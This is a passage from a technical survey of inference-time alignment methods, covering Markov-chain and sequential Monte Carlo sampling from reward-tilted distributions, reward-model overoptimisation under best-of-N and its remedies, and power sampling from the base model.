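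The chains also moved unevenly. At small $\beta$, most accepted changes fell near the end of the sentence, where they altered little, and the chains often regenerated the text they already had. They could also stay at a high-scoring translation for many steps.

QUEST's published pseudocode stores a translation only when the program accepts a move. It omits the repeats that step 3 of Metropolis–Hastings records, which changes the sampled distribution. In the six-completion example with fresh proposals, V2 would make up 20% of the stored states instead of 36%, because the chain tends to stay at V2 once it arrives.

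### QAlign: a vote over the chain

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) turned QUEST into a general method called QAlign. QAlign runs the cut-and-regenerate chain with the tilted distribution as its target, then picks one output from the chain's states. It picks by majority vote for tasks with a short final answer and by minimum Bayes risk for free-form text, returning the completion with the highest average word overlap with all the others.

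The main comparison started from Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model trained on example responses but not yet on preferences, and used the Tülu 3 reward model. Faria and Smith set $\beta$ to 0.5 throughout, a value at which QAlign accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K. They also compared QAlign with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model's weights on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The DPO model had been trained on 271,000 pairs and took a majority vote over its samples. Every method had 1,024 samples per question. In the table, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, MMLU-Redux tests academic knowledge, and IFEval tests whether responses follow detailed instructions.

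| Accuracy (%) | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Weighted vote | QAlign | DPO, then majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

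QAlign beat every other method applied to the same model on all five benchmarks. Its average was also higher than DPO's, but most of that lead comes from TruthfulQA, and DPO was ahead by less than a point on three benchmarks.

Comparing methods at equal sample counts slightly understates QAlign's efficiency, because QAlign regenerates only half a completion per step on average and so produces about half as many tokens. Faria and Smith also plotted error against total computation, and QAlign had the lowest average error at the largest budgets. But the fixed budget puts best-of-N at a disadvantage, because its accuracy had already passed its peak by 1,024 samples. A developer who chose N on held-out questions would have gotten higher accuracy than the table shows.

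In weighted voting, each sample's vote counts $e^{r/\beta}$, which corrects for drawing the samples from $p$ instead of $q^*$. Weighted voting and the Markov chain therefore converge to the same answer as the budget grows. The eight-point gap between them after 1,024 samples means that at least one was still far from that limit. Faria and Smith attribute the gap to independent sampling, which they say seldom reaches the high-reward texts that dominate the weighted vote, whereas the chain moves towards them.

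### Whether extra steps can cause overoptimisation

Faria and Smith argue that more computation brings QAlign closer to a fixed target, while best-of-N optimises harder as N grows. Assuming roughly normal scores, they matched best-of-N to a tilted distribution with the same most likely reward. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 corresponds to $\beta \approx 0.62$ and best-of-1,024 to $\beta \approx 0.32$, whereas QAlign's $\beta$ stays the same however much computation is used.

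Their experiments fit this account. In a separate test, they trained a reward model for mathematics and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with up to 4,096 samples per problem. On GSM8K, best-of-N was better than QAlign for a while, but then its error rate began to rise while QAlign's kept falling.

The fixed target limits how far the reward model's errors lower accuracy, but accuracy can still fall because the target includes those errors. In the six-completion chain, accuracy peaks at 0.535 after one or two steps, then falls to 0.476 as the chain spends more time at V2. Best-of-N's accuracy falls to zero.

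At $\beta = 1$, the target's answer marginals are 0.476 for 12, 0.408 for 9 and 0.117 for 15, so a vote over enough of the chain's states returns the correct answer, 12. Once $1/\beta$ exceeds about 1.19, the answer 9 has the largest marginal, and running the chain longer makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer. Tuning $\beta$ on this prompt to a 50% acceptance rate would give $1/\beta \approx 1.44$, which is above that threshold. The acceptance rate depends on how widely the scores vary, not on whether they are correct.

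Real benchmarks mix prompts of both kinds. QAlign's steadily improving curves imply only that the harmful ones were a minority with these reward models. When Faria and Smith switched to GSM-Symbolic, which alters the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant clauses, the mathematics reward model became less reliable, and QAlign needed a large budget just to match a plain majority vote. They interpret this as robustness, and QAlign did hold up better than best-of-N and weighted voting, but on that benchmark the reward model no longer improved on majority voting.

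### Growing many completions at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works on unfinished texts, called particles. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the usual cycle:

1. Extend every particle by one token or one reasoning step.
2. Multiply its weight by a factor that corrects for the difference between the target and the distribution that proposed the extension.
3. If a few particles hold most of the weight, draw a new set with replacement, in proportion to the weights, and make the weights equal again.

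The third step, resampling, copies promising beginnings and drops poor ones. Programs usually decide when to resample using the effective sample size, $1/\sum_i W_i^2$, where the $W_i$ are the particles' weights scaled to sum to 1. Many resample when it drops below half the number of particles. Four particles with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have an effective sample size of 1.9, which is below the threshold of 2, so these programs would resample.

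A reward model that scores only finished texts gives no basis for weighting unfinished ones. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, solved this by learning estimates of future reward, called twist functions. The ideal twist for a prefix is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over everything the base model might write next:

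$$\psi(y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

When the base model proposes the extensions, the method multiplies each particle's weight by $\psi(y_{\le t})/\psi(y_{<t})$, so a particle gains weight when its latest token raises the estimate $\psi$. At the final token, the actual value of $e^{r/\beta}$ replaces the estimate. Because of this replacement, the method still reaches the correct target with enough particles, although poor twists waste some of them.

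Suppose that V1 and V2 share a first line, the three correct completions share another, and W1 has its own. At $\beta = 1$ the ideal twists for these lines are 4.19, 2.72 and 1. With 100 particles, resampling would on average raise the number on the V1–V2 line from 25 to 41, but the number on the correct line only from 45 to 48. An ideal twist predicts the reward model's score, so it steers particles towards V2 before the flawed text is generated.

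Zhao and colleagues trained twists contrastively, raising the estimates for prefixes that the true score weighted heavily and lowering them for prefixes that the current twists weighted too heavily. They also used the twists to choose tokens, multiplying each token's base probability by the twist of the resulting prefix.

One experiment tested how well these methods sample rare outputs, as a stand-in for finding unwanted behaviour before release. It used a story-writing model of 33 million parameters, and the target contained only stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding one by plain sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Weighting complete samples from the base model usually failed because none of them qualified. SMC with learned twists sampled almost exactly from the target with enough particles, and using the twists to choose tokens reduced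 the number needed by orders of magnitude. When tokens were chosen this way, resampling made no visible difference, so the gain came from the learned twists.

Zhao and colleagues could verify that the sampling was nearly exact because a single exact draw from the target lets SMC bound $\log Z$ from above as well as below. A small gap between the bounds guarantees that the samples are close to the target distribution. Benchmark accuracy, the main measure for QAlign, can't establish that closeness.

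### Errors in scores for unfinished texts

Twists need training for each new reward. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) avoided this by using existing process reward models for mathematics. They treated each step's score as the probability that the step is acceptable and aimed for solutions whose steps are all acceptable. After each step, they resampled the particles so that those with higher scores were more likely to survive.

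Beam search, the closest deterministic alternative, always keeps the highest-scoring partial solutions. Puri and colleagues argue that this relies too heavily on the scores, since one wrong score can permanently eliminate a good solution. On mathematics benchmarks, their method achieved comparable results with between a quarter and a sixteenth of the budget of such searches. With 4 particles, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model surpassed GPT-4o.

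Random resampling doesn't remove the errors, and small ones can build up. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. A base model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and the target is text without any c. An estimator of future reward is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in a by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$. A program that picks each letter using these estimates writes a with probability $(1+\varepsilon)/(2+\varepsilon)$ instead of one half, which is 0.524 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Over 1,000 letters, the expected excess of 24 is only 1.5 standard deviations, which could plausibly occur by chance. Over 10,000 letters, the excess is nearly five standard deviations, and the output distribution hardly overlaps with the target distribution.

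The proposed remedy, VGB, is a Markov chain on unfinished texts. At each step it either adds a token or deletes the last one, with probabilities that depend on the estimates and the base model. Estimates of unfinished texts affect the chain's path, but its long-run distribution over finished texts is exactly the tilted one. In tests on balanced brackets and on generating test cases for Python code, VGB matched the intended distributions better than methods that never delete tokens.

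Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, worked out how accurate the estimates must be for SMC to be efficient. They measure how much the estimate for a prefix differs from the average estimate one step later. If this inconsistency is at most of order $1/T$ for a solution of $T$ steps, computation grows only polynomially with $T$, so longer solutions need more accurate estimates at every step. Without any guidance on partial solutions, computation grows exponentially with $T$ in the worst case.

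### Serial chains and parallel particles

A chain must finish one completion before it can revise it. A QAlign run with 1,024 states generates about 512 completions' worth of tokens one after another, whereas 1,024 independent samples can run at once on enough hardware. In Faria and colleagues' translation tests, 128 chain steps took six hours for 2,000 texts on one graphics processor, while 128 ordinary samples took one hour, even though the chain generated half as many tokens. Part of the delay came from the large scoring model, which had to score every candidate before the next step could begin. Running several chains at once produces more samples but doesn't shorten the time each chain needs to approach its target distribution.

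Particles advance together in one batch, stopping only to compare weights and copy particles. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) compared the running times of Metropolis–Hastings and a particle method on the same target, a sharpened version of the base model that uses no reward. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Metropolis–Hastings took 28.3 times as long as ordinary decoding and the particle method took 1.61 times as long. Their accuracies were close, at 70.6% and 71.5%. A reward model would add scoring time to both methods, so the ratio may differ for tilted targets, but Metropolis–Hastings would still have to accept or reject each proposal before making the next.

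Markov chains have an advantage over particle methods when the sample must be very close to the target. In Zhu and Lu's bounds, halving the permitted error doubles the computation SMC needs, while a chain that corrects guided samples with Metropolis–Hastings needs only a fixed number of extra steps. However, the chain's bound grows as $T^3$ in the solution length $T$, compared with $T^2$ for SMC. Puri and colleagues also tried particle Gibbs, a hybrid that repeats the particle run and carries one completion from each round to the next. It helped only when each round had a fairly large number of particles.

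## Why more samples can give worse answers under an imperfect reward, 2024 to 2026

From 2024 on, several teams studied which reward model errors cause the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had measured, and whether a better selection rule could avoid the fall.

### When the errors have heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes a completion's score as its true reward plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than every exponential $e^{-ct}$ with $c > 0$. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

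A very high score usually reflects a lot of quality and some luck when the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, but it more likely comes from one enormous error when the error is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the tail of true reward, the average true reward of completions scoring above a threshold returns to that of a random sample as the threshold keeps rising.

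They also simulated best-of-N, with $N$ from 1 to 65,536 and 100 trials per setting. True reward had a standard deviation of 2 and the error, in most settings, a standard deviation of 1, so ordinary differences in score mostly reflected quality. With normal errors, true reward kept rising as $N$ grew. They then tried three moderately heavy-tailed error distributions, each with two distributions of true reward. In five of these six cases, true reward peaked at around 100 to 1,000 samples and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably improved true reward.

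Reward errors that are independent of quality can make the extra samples useless, but they can't make best-of-N worse on average than a single sample. Whatever the errors are, a better completion is at least as likely to be selected as a worse one. If accuracy falls below that of a single sample, as in the six-completion example, the errors must be related to quality.

### Why a KL penalty does not help

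The usual safeguard charges for divergence from the base model. With heavy tails, a very high average score can cost almost nothing. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the base model. A modified model could raise the probability of errors above one million from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-4}$ and otherwise leave the distribution alone. This would raise the average score by about 150, at a divergence of

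$$10^{-4} \times \left(\log 10^{14} - 1\right) \approx 0.003$$

Only one output in 10,000 changes, so true quality is practically the same as the base model's. Kwa and colleagues proved the general version, in which the average score can be made arbitrarily high while the divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. This is impossible if the error has light tails. For example, if the error exceeded $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising the average by just 1 in the same way would require a divergence of about 1.

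The tilted distribution doesn't exist for heavy-tailed scores, because the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$. A real reward model has finitely many possible inputs, so calling its scores heavy-tailed means only that a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over their range.

The proof shows that bad solutions with low divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Training did go wrong in much this way when Kwa and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 1 billion parameters and added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to its reward. They adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5. The score passed one billion while the text filled up with "the". They note that clipping the rewards, a common precaution, would have prevented this.

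The two open reward models they examined looked light-tailed. One model's scores for 16,000 responses sampled from Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best sequence was so improbable that returning it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Best-of-N could draw more than a million samples with the same divergence.

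Heavy tails therefore probably do not explain the declines that researchers have measured with such models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward's errors depend on a completion's quality. They sketch a case in which the errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but occur only for completions of middling quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre completions that the reward overrates, and stricter selection never reaches the excellent ones.

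### Coverage, and the best result any method can guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how much true reward any method can guarantee with a flawed reward model. (They are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who analysed voting.) They define a method's regret as the average true reward under some better distribution $q$, such as one that returns only correct answers, minus the average under the method.

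Two quantities set the limit. One is the reward model's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary samples from the base model. The other is the coverage coefficient,

$$C = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

which measures how much more often $q$ produces its outputs than the base model does. For the perfect method in the six-completion example, $C = 2.22$. If correct completions had a total probability of 0.001, $C$ would be 1,000.

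When $C$ is large, a reward model can have a small average error under the base model and still be badly wrong about completions that the base model rarely produces. Huang and colleagues proved that for any method and any coverage limit $C$ of at least 16, up to the largest that the base model permits, there is a case in which the shortfall is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. More computation cannot overcome this shortfall, because it comes from information that the reward model lacks.

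For best-of-N with rewards between 0 and 1, they proved that, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because the pool is more likely to contain a good completion. The second term rises because best-of-N can return a wrongly scored completion up to $N$ times as often as a single sample would. The average squared error on selected completions can therefore be as large as $N\varepsilon^2$, and the average error as large as its square root. If correct completions in the example have a true reward of 1 and the others 0, V2's error of 2 gives $\varepsilon^2 = 0.125 \times 2^2 = 0.5$. At $N = 3$, the bound on the average error is 1.22, and the actual average error is 0.66.

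The two terms balance at $N \approx (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where the shortfall is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon^2 = 0.00001$, this gives about 215 samples and a shortfall of about 0.046, while the lower limit for any method is of order 0.01. Huang and colleagues constructed cases in which best-of-N does this badly, so the gap isn't just a result of how the bound was proved.

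Best-of-N does much better under a stricter form of coverage, the largest value of $q(y)/p(y)$ over all answers $y$. If that value is modest, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ nearly reaches the limit. The two forms of coverage are equal when answers are either right or wrong and $q$ returns the correct ones in proportion to their base probabilities, but they can differ enormously when quality comes in degrees.

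### A pessimistic selection rule

In best-of-N, $N$ determines both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate these roles. Their algorithm replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the $\chi^2$ divergence, which averages the squared change in relative probability and so charges more for making rare completions common. They call it pessimistic because it treats high scores on rare completions as possible errors. The target distribution is

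$$q(y) = p(y)\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the threshold $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To sample from it, a program does the following:

1. Draw $N$ completions and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ for which the weights $\max(0, (r-\lambda)/\beta)$ average 1 over the pool.
3. Draw a second pool and go through it, accepting each completion with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
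4. Return the first completion accepted, or one extra draw if the program accepts none.

The weights grow in proportion to the score above the threshold, while the tilted distribution's weights grow exponentially. The target is easy to compute for the six completions.

| $\beta$ | Chance of the correct answer | Chance of V2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.585 | 0.288 |
| 0.7 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 | 0.587 | 0.413 |
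| 0.2 | 0.293 | 0.707 |
| 0.125 or less | 0 | 1 |

At $\beta = 0.7$, accuracy is 0.643, compared with 0.494 for the best tilted distribution and 0.593 for best-of-3. Increasing $N$ is safe with this algorithm because larger pools bring the output closer to the distribution for this $\beta$ and don't push it towards V2. But a small enough $\beta$ still selects only V2, so the user has to choose a suitable value.

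The guarantee for a fixed $\beta$ is

$$\text{shortfall} \lesssim \sqrt{C\varepsilon^2} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

for every sufficiently large $N$. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes all three terms the same size and matches the limit for any method. Nobody knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$ for a real prompt, so in practice $\beta$ needs tuning. The number of samples required grows like $1/\beta$, or about 1,000 in the numerical case above. Rejection sampling from the tilted distribution needs a number that grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

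Huang and colleagues call the algorithm scaling-monotone, which is slightly stronger than what they proved. Performance can decline with $N$ if it starts above the guarantee, but it can't drop below the guarantee.

They compared the pessimistic method with best-of-N on GSM8K, MATH and college-level multiple-choice questions from MMLU, using reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters. They fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples and used the best-performing $\beta$ for the pessimistic method. On GSM8K with Mistral-7B and the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 12.1% relative to a single sample, while the pessimistic method raised it by 4.2%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 63.7% and the pessimistic method raised it by 53.2%.

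Fixing $N$ at 8,192 favours the pessimistic method where overoptimisation is severe. When Huang and colleagues also tuned $N$, the pessimistic method and best-of-N performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks having right-or-wrong answers, since their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N is near-optimal for such tasks. The main experiments therefore support the claim that the pessimistic method is robust to large $N$, but they don't test its theoretical advantage over well-tuned best-of-N.

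### Sriraman and Block's reply

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) replied to the earlier paper at that year's Conference on Learning Theory. Adam Block co-wrote both papers. The reply argues that the earlier proofs measure the wrong things for tasks in which quality comes in degrees, though it doesn't dispute the proofs themselves. It makes three changes.

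Sriraman and Block instead measure success by the win rate over the base model, judged by true reward. Like Gui and colleagues, they prefer this measure because people supply comparisons rather than numerical rewards.

The reward model's error becomes $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the average rate at which the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two base samples is better. A disagreement involving a tie counts as half. In the six-completion example, this rate is 0.166. If V2 scored 200 instead of 2, best-of-N would behave exactly as before and the pairwise error would not change, but the squared error would rise from 0.5 to about 5,000.

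Coverage becomes the amount of probability that the better distribution $q$ places beyond $M$ times the base model's:

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \sum_y \max\big(0,\ q(y) - M\,p(y)\big)$$

With these changes, the shortfall in best-of-N's win rate is at most of order $N\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$, ignoring logarithmic factors. A matching lower bound shows that no method that samples from the base model and scores the results can guarantee a substantially smaller shortfall. Best-of-N was suboptimal before these changes, but is now optimal if $N$ is well chosen. The earlier bad cases relied on rare completions with very large true rewards. Missing these completions greatly lowers the average reward but hardly affects how often a method wins.

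In both analyses, increasing $N$ indefinitely with a flawed reward model leads to overoptimisation, and well-tuned best-of-N is near-optimal when the true reward is binary. In the binary case, the win rate is one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so win rate and average true reward rank methods identically. The analyses differ only when quality is graded, where the choice of measure matters. A method that gives a slightly better answer 90% of the time and a disastrous one 10% of the time has a win rate of 0.9. For a user who cares about the disasters, average true reward is more informative, provided it can be measured.

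Sriraman and Block also propose a simpler method to guard against large $N$. It draws $N$ completions, keeps the top-scoring $1/M$ of them, and returns one of these at random. However large $N$ is, no completion becomes much more than $M$ times likelier than in a single draw from the model. They proved that this method reaches the optimal win rate if $M$ is well chosen, and that the $\chi^2$ method can do arbitrarily worse by the same measure.

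In the six-completion example with a large pool, $M = 2$ gives an accuracy of 0.75. The best $M$ is about 1.74, which removes W1 and V1, keeps everything else, and gives an accuracy of 0.783. This beats the $\chi^2$ method because V2 gets no extra weight for its higher score once it is in the top group. Accuracy falls to 0.50 at $M = 4$, and $M = 8$ always returns V2. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the dominant method when nobody needs protection against large $N$.

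### Finding the peak with labelled samples

The simplest remedy is to find where true reward peaks and stop there. Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to do this for best-of-N, soft best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, their variant with a random number of samples. It requires a set of completions with both the reward model's scores and true rewards. The true rewards might come from people, or from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune then works in three steps:

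1. Convert each score to its quantile $u$ among the base model's completions.
2. Use the labelled completions to estimate the true reward $r^*(u)$ at each quantile.
3. Find the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the expected true reward.

For best-of-N, the third step means solving

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

In the six-completion example, the solution is $N = 2.57$, which rounds to 3, the correct number of samples. Best-of-Poisson is most accurate with an average of 2.79 samples, where its accuracy is 0.548. This is lower than best-of-3's 0.593, partly because the random number of samples is sometimes 1.

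Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking" to justify searching for a single peak. It shows that true reward changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. This allows for steady improvement, so despite its name, the theorem doesn't prove that overoptimisation must happen.

Even that conclusion needs a further condition. The theorem covers any bounded true reward, but true reward can rise, fall and rise again as $N$ grows. For example, if the only good completions are those between the top 10% and the top 0.1% of scores and those in the top 0.001%, best-of-N returns a good completion about 10% of the time at $N = 1$, 91% at 100, 10% at 10,000 and nearly 100% at one million. A single peak is a reasonable assumption when quality rises with the score and then falls, as in the six-completion example, but in other cases HedgeTune could select the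 wrong turning point.

Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made true reward fall as the score rose among the highest-scoring responses. When this affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N with roughly 50 or more samples. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning the temperature avoided the decline in true reward. When a reward model was misleading throughout, it was best to ignore it and return an ordinary sample.

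HedgeTune calibrates one setting in advance, but the best $N$ can vary from prompt to prompt, and a setting calibrated on one kind of prompt may not suit another.

### Penalising completions the reward model finds unfamiliar

The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) doesn't need true rewards. It adapts a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't predict, but penalises unpredictability instead.

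The base model writes responses to a set of training prompts, and a small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on them. The predictor should do well on typical text and badly on unusual text, so its error measures how unfamiliar a response is. At inference time, the program subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the completion with the highest adjusted score. The method requires access to the reward model's internals but no labels, and the user must still choose the weight of the penalty.

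Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the results on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, show how well it transfers. The table gives the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at 512 samples.

| Accuracy (%), peak / at 512 samples | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
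|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. On the two harder benchmarks, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar completion. This suggests the reward model was a poor guide there, and that much of the benefit came from preferring typical responses. Majority voting also favours what the model typically produces and needs no labels, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

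In one of the paper's examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the required answer format, an omission that is rare among typical responses, so the penalty may catch formatting faults more easily than errors in reasoning.

Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's activations with about half the error of the small ones, but their accuracy at 512 samples was usually lower (78.4% to 80.2%, against 81.3% to 82.2% for the small ones). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor that also works on unusual text can no longer be used to detect it. Replacing the reward model's activations with those of a random network worked much worse, with at most 74.9% accuracy at 512 samples.

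### Adapting to the scores on each prompt

In *Best-of-Tails* (March 2026), Hsu, Lei and Chen argue that no fixed strength of selection suits every prompt. When high scores are very rare, strong selection is needed to find them. When many completions score near the maximum, their analysis favours weaker selection. They call the second case heavy-tailed, meaning that scores concentrate near an upper limit, whereas Kwa and colleagues use the term for errors that can be extremely large.

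Best-of-Tails rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and sorts them from the highest, $r_{(1)}$, downwards. It then estimates the tail from the top $K$ scores, where $K$ is about $\sqrt{N}$:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

A large $\hat\kappa$ means that the top scores crowd towards 1. The method converts it to a number $a = 1 + \hat\kappa/(\hat\kappa+\kappa_0)$, where $\kappa_0$ is a reference value, and picks a completion at random with weights

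$$\left(1 + (a-1)\frac{r}{\beta}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

As $a$ approaches 1, these weights become the exponential weights of soft best-of-N, and at $a = 2$ they are linear in the score. With $\beta = 0.1$, a completion that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times under the linear one.

Suppose the top four of nine samples on one prompt score 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.80. Then $\hat\kappa = 1.61$, and with $\kappa_0 = 0.1$ the method sets $a = 1.94$, close to the cautious end. If the top four scores on another prompt are 0.50, 0.48, 0.46 and 0.44, then $\hat\kappa = 0.07$ and $a = 1.43$, so the method selects more aggressively.

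Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and a set of everyday instructions, with up to 1,024 samples. The pessimistic method stopped improving early. With best-of-N and soft best-of-N, true reward eventually fell as $N$ grew. Best-of-Tails avoided their later decline and reached higher true reward than the pessimistic method.

Part of that advantage may come from how they define the pessimistic method. Their formula omits the threshold $\lambda$ that Huang and colleagues subtract from the scores, so the weights are proportional to the score and no setting can concentrate selection on the best completions. The original algorithm can favor those completions much more strongly when $\beta$ is small.

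Best-of-Tails needs no true rewards to estimate the tail, but it needs a known maximum score and values for $\beta$, $\kappa_0$ and $K$. In the experiments, $\kappa_0$ was the median estimate across prompts. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples and can mislead when the scores form several clusters. The estimate also depends only on the reward model's scores, so if V2 were correct and C1, C2 and C3 were wrong, the six-completion example would produce the same estimate and the same caution, even though it would then be best to trust the highest score.

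## Power sampling: favouring completions the base model finds likely, from October 2025

Best-of-N and tilting need a score from outside the model, and majority voting needs short answers that can be tallied. In October 2025, Karan and Du asked whether a base model could match one trained by reinforcement learning while returning a single output, with no further training, reward model or verifier.

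Karan and Du started from a dispute over what reinforcement learning does for reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's first attempt more reliable, but several research groups had found that base models overtake their trained versions in pass@k once k is large. The trained models also tend to write text that was already likely under the base model. Training may therefore mostly sharpen the base distribution, moving probability towards outputs that were already likely. Karan and Du reasoned that, if so, one should be able to write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it directly.

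They chose the power distribution, which raises the base probability of each whole completion to an exponent $\alpha$ above 1 and renormalises:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

If one completion is twice as likely as another under $p$, it is 16 times as likely under $p^\alpha$ with $\alpha = 4$. Since $p^\alpha = p\,e^{(\alpha-1)\log p}$, sampling from $p^\alpha$ means sampling from a tilted distribution whose reward is the completion's own log-probability, with $\beta = 1/(\alpha-1)$. The Markov chain and particle methods for tilted distributions therefore apply, without a reward model.

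Power sampling bets that likelier completions are more often correct. In the six-completion example the bet fails, because the likeliest completion, W1, is wrong.

| $\alpha$ | Chance of 12 (correct) | Chance of 15 | Chance of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.358 | 0.477 | 0.166 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.801 | 0.048 |

V2, the completion the reward model overrated, loses almost all its probability. The correct answer loses most of its probability too, because it is split across three derivations, each half as likely as W1.

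### A sum of powers and a power of sums

Raising the probabilities of whole completions to a power differs from lowering the temperature, even though both use the same exponent. Suppose a model writes two-token texts, with probability 0.40 for "ab" and 0.20 each for "ba", "bb" and "bc". With $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution squares the probability of each text. Texts that start with "a" get a weight of $0.40^2 = 0.16$ and texts that start with "b" get $3 \times 0.20^2 = 0.12$, so power sampling starts with "a" 57% of the time. When choosing the first token, a temperature of 1/2 squares the total probability of all texts that start with it. This gives $0.40^2 = 0.16$ for "a" and $0.60^2 = 0.36$ for "b", so sampling starts with "a" only 31% of the time.

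In general, the two methods give a candidate token $y_t$ these weights:

$$\text{power: } \sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{\le t},\, y_{>t})^\alpha \qquad\qquad \text{low temperature: } \Big(\sum_{y_{>t}} p(y_{\le t},\, y_{>t})\Big)^{\alpha}$$

Power sampling favours a token that leads to a few likely continuations, while low-temperature sampling favours one that leads to many unlikely continuations if their total probability is large. Karan and Du work out when the two methods disagree. Suppose one token has a single continuation, and a second, likelier token has $N$ equally likely continuations. The power distribution gives more weight to the first token if its probability is more than $N^{-(1-1/\alpha)}$ times the second's. With $N = 10$ and $\alpha = 4$, this threshold is about 18% of the second token's probability.

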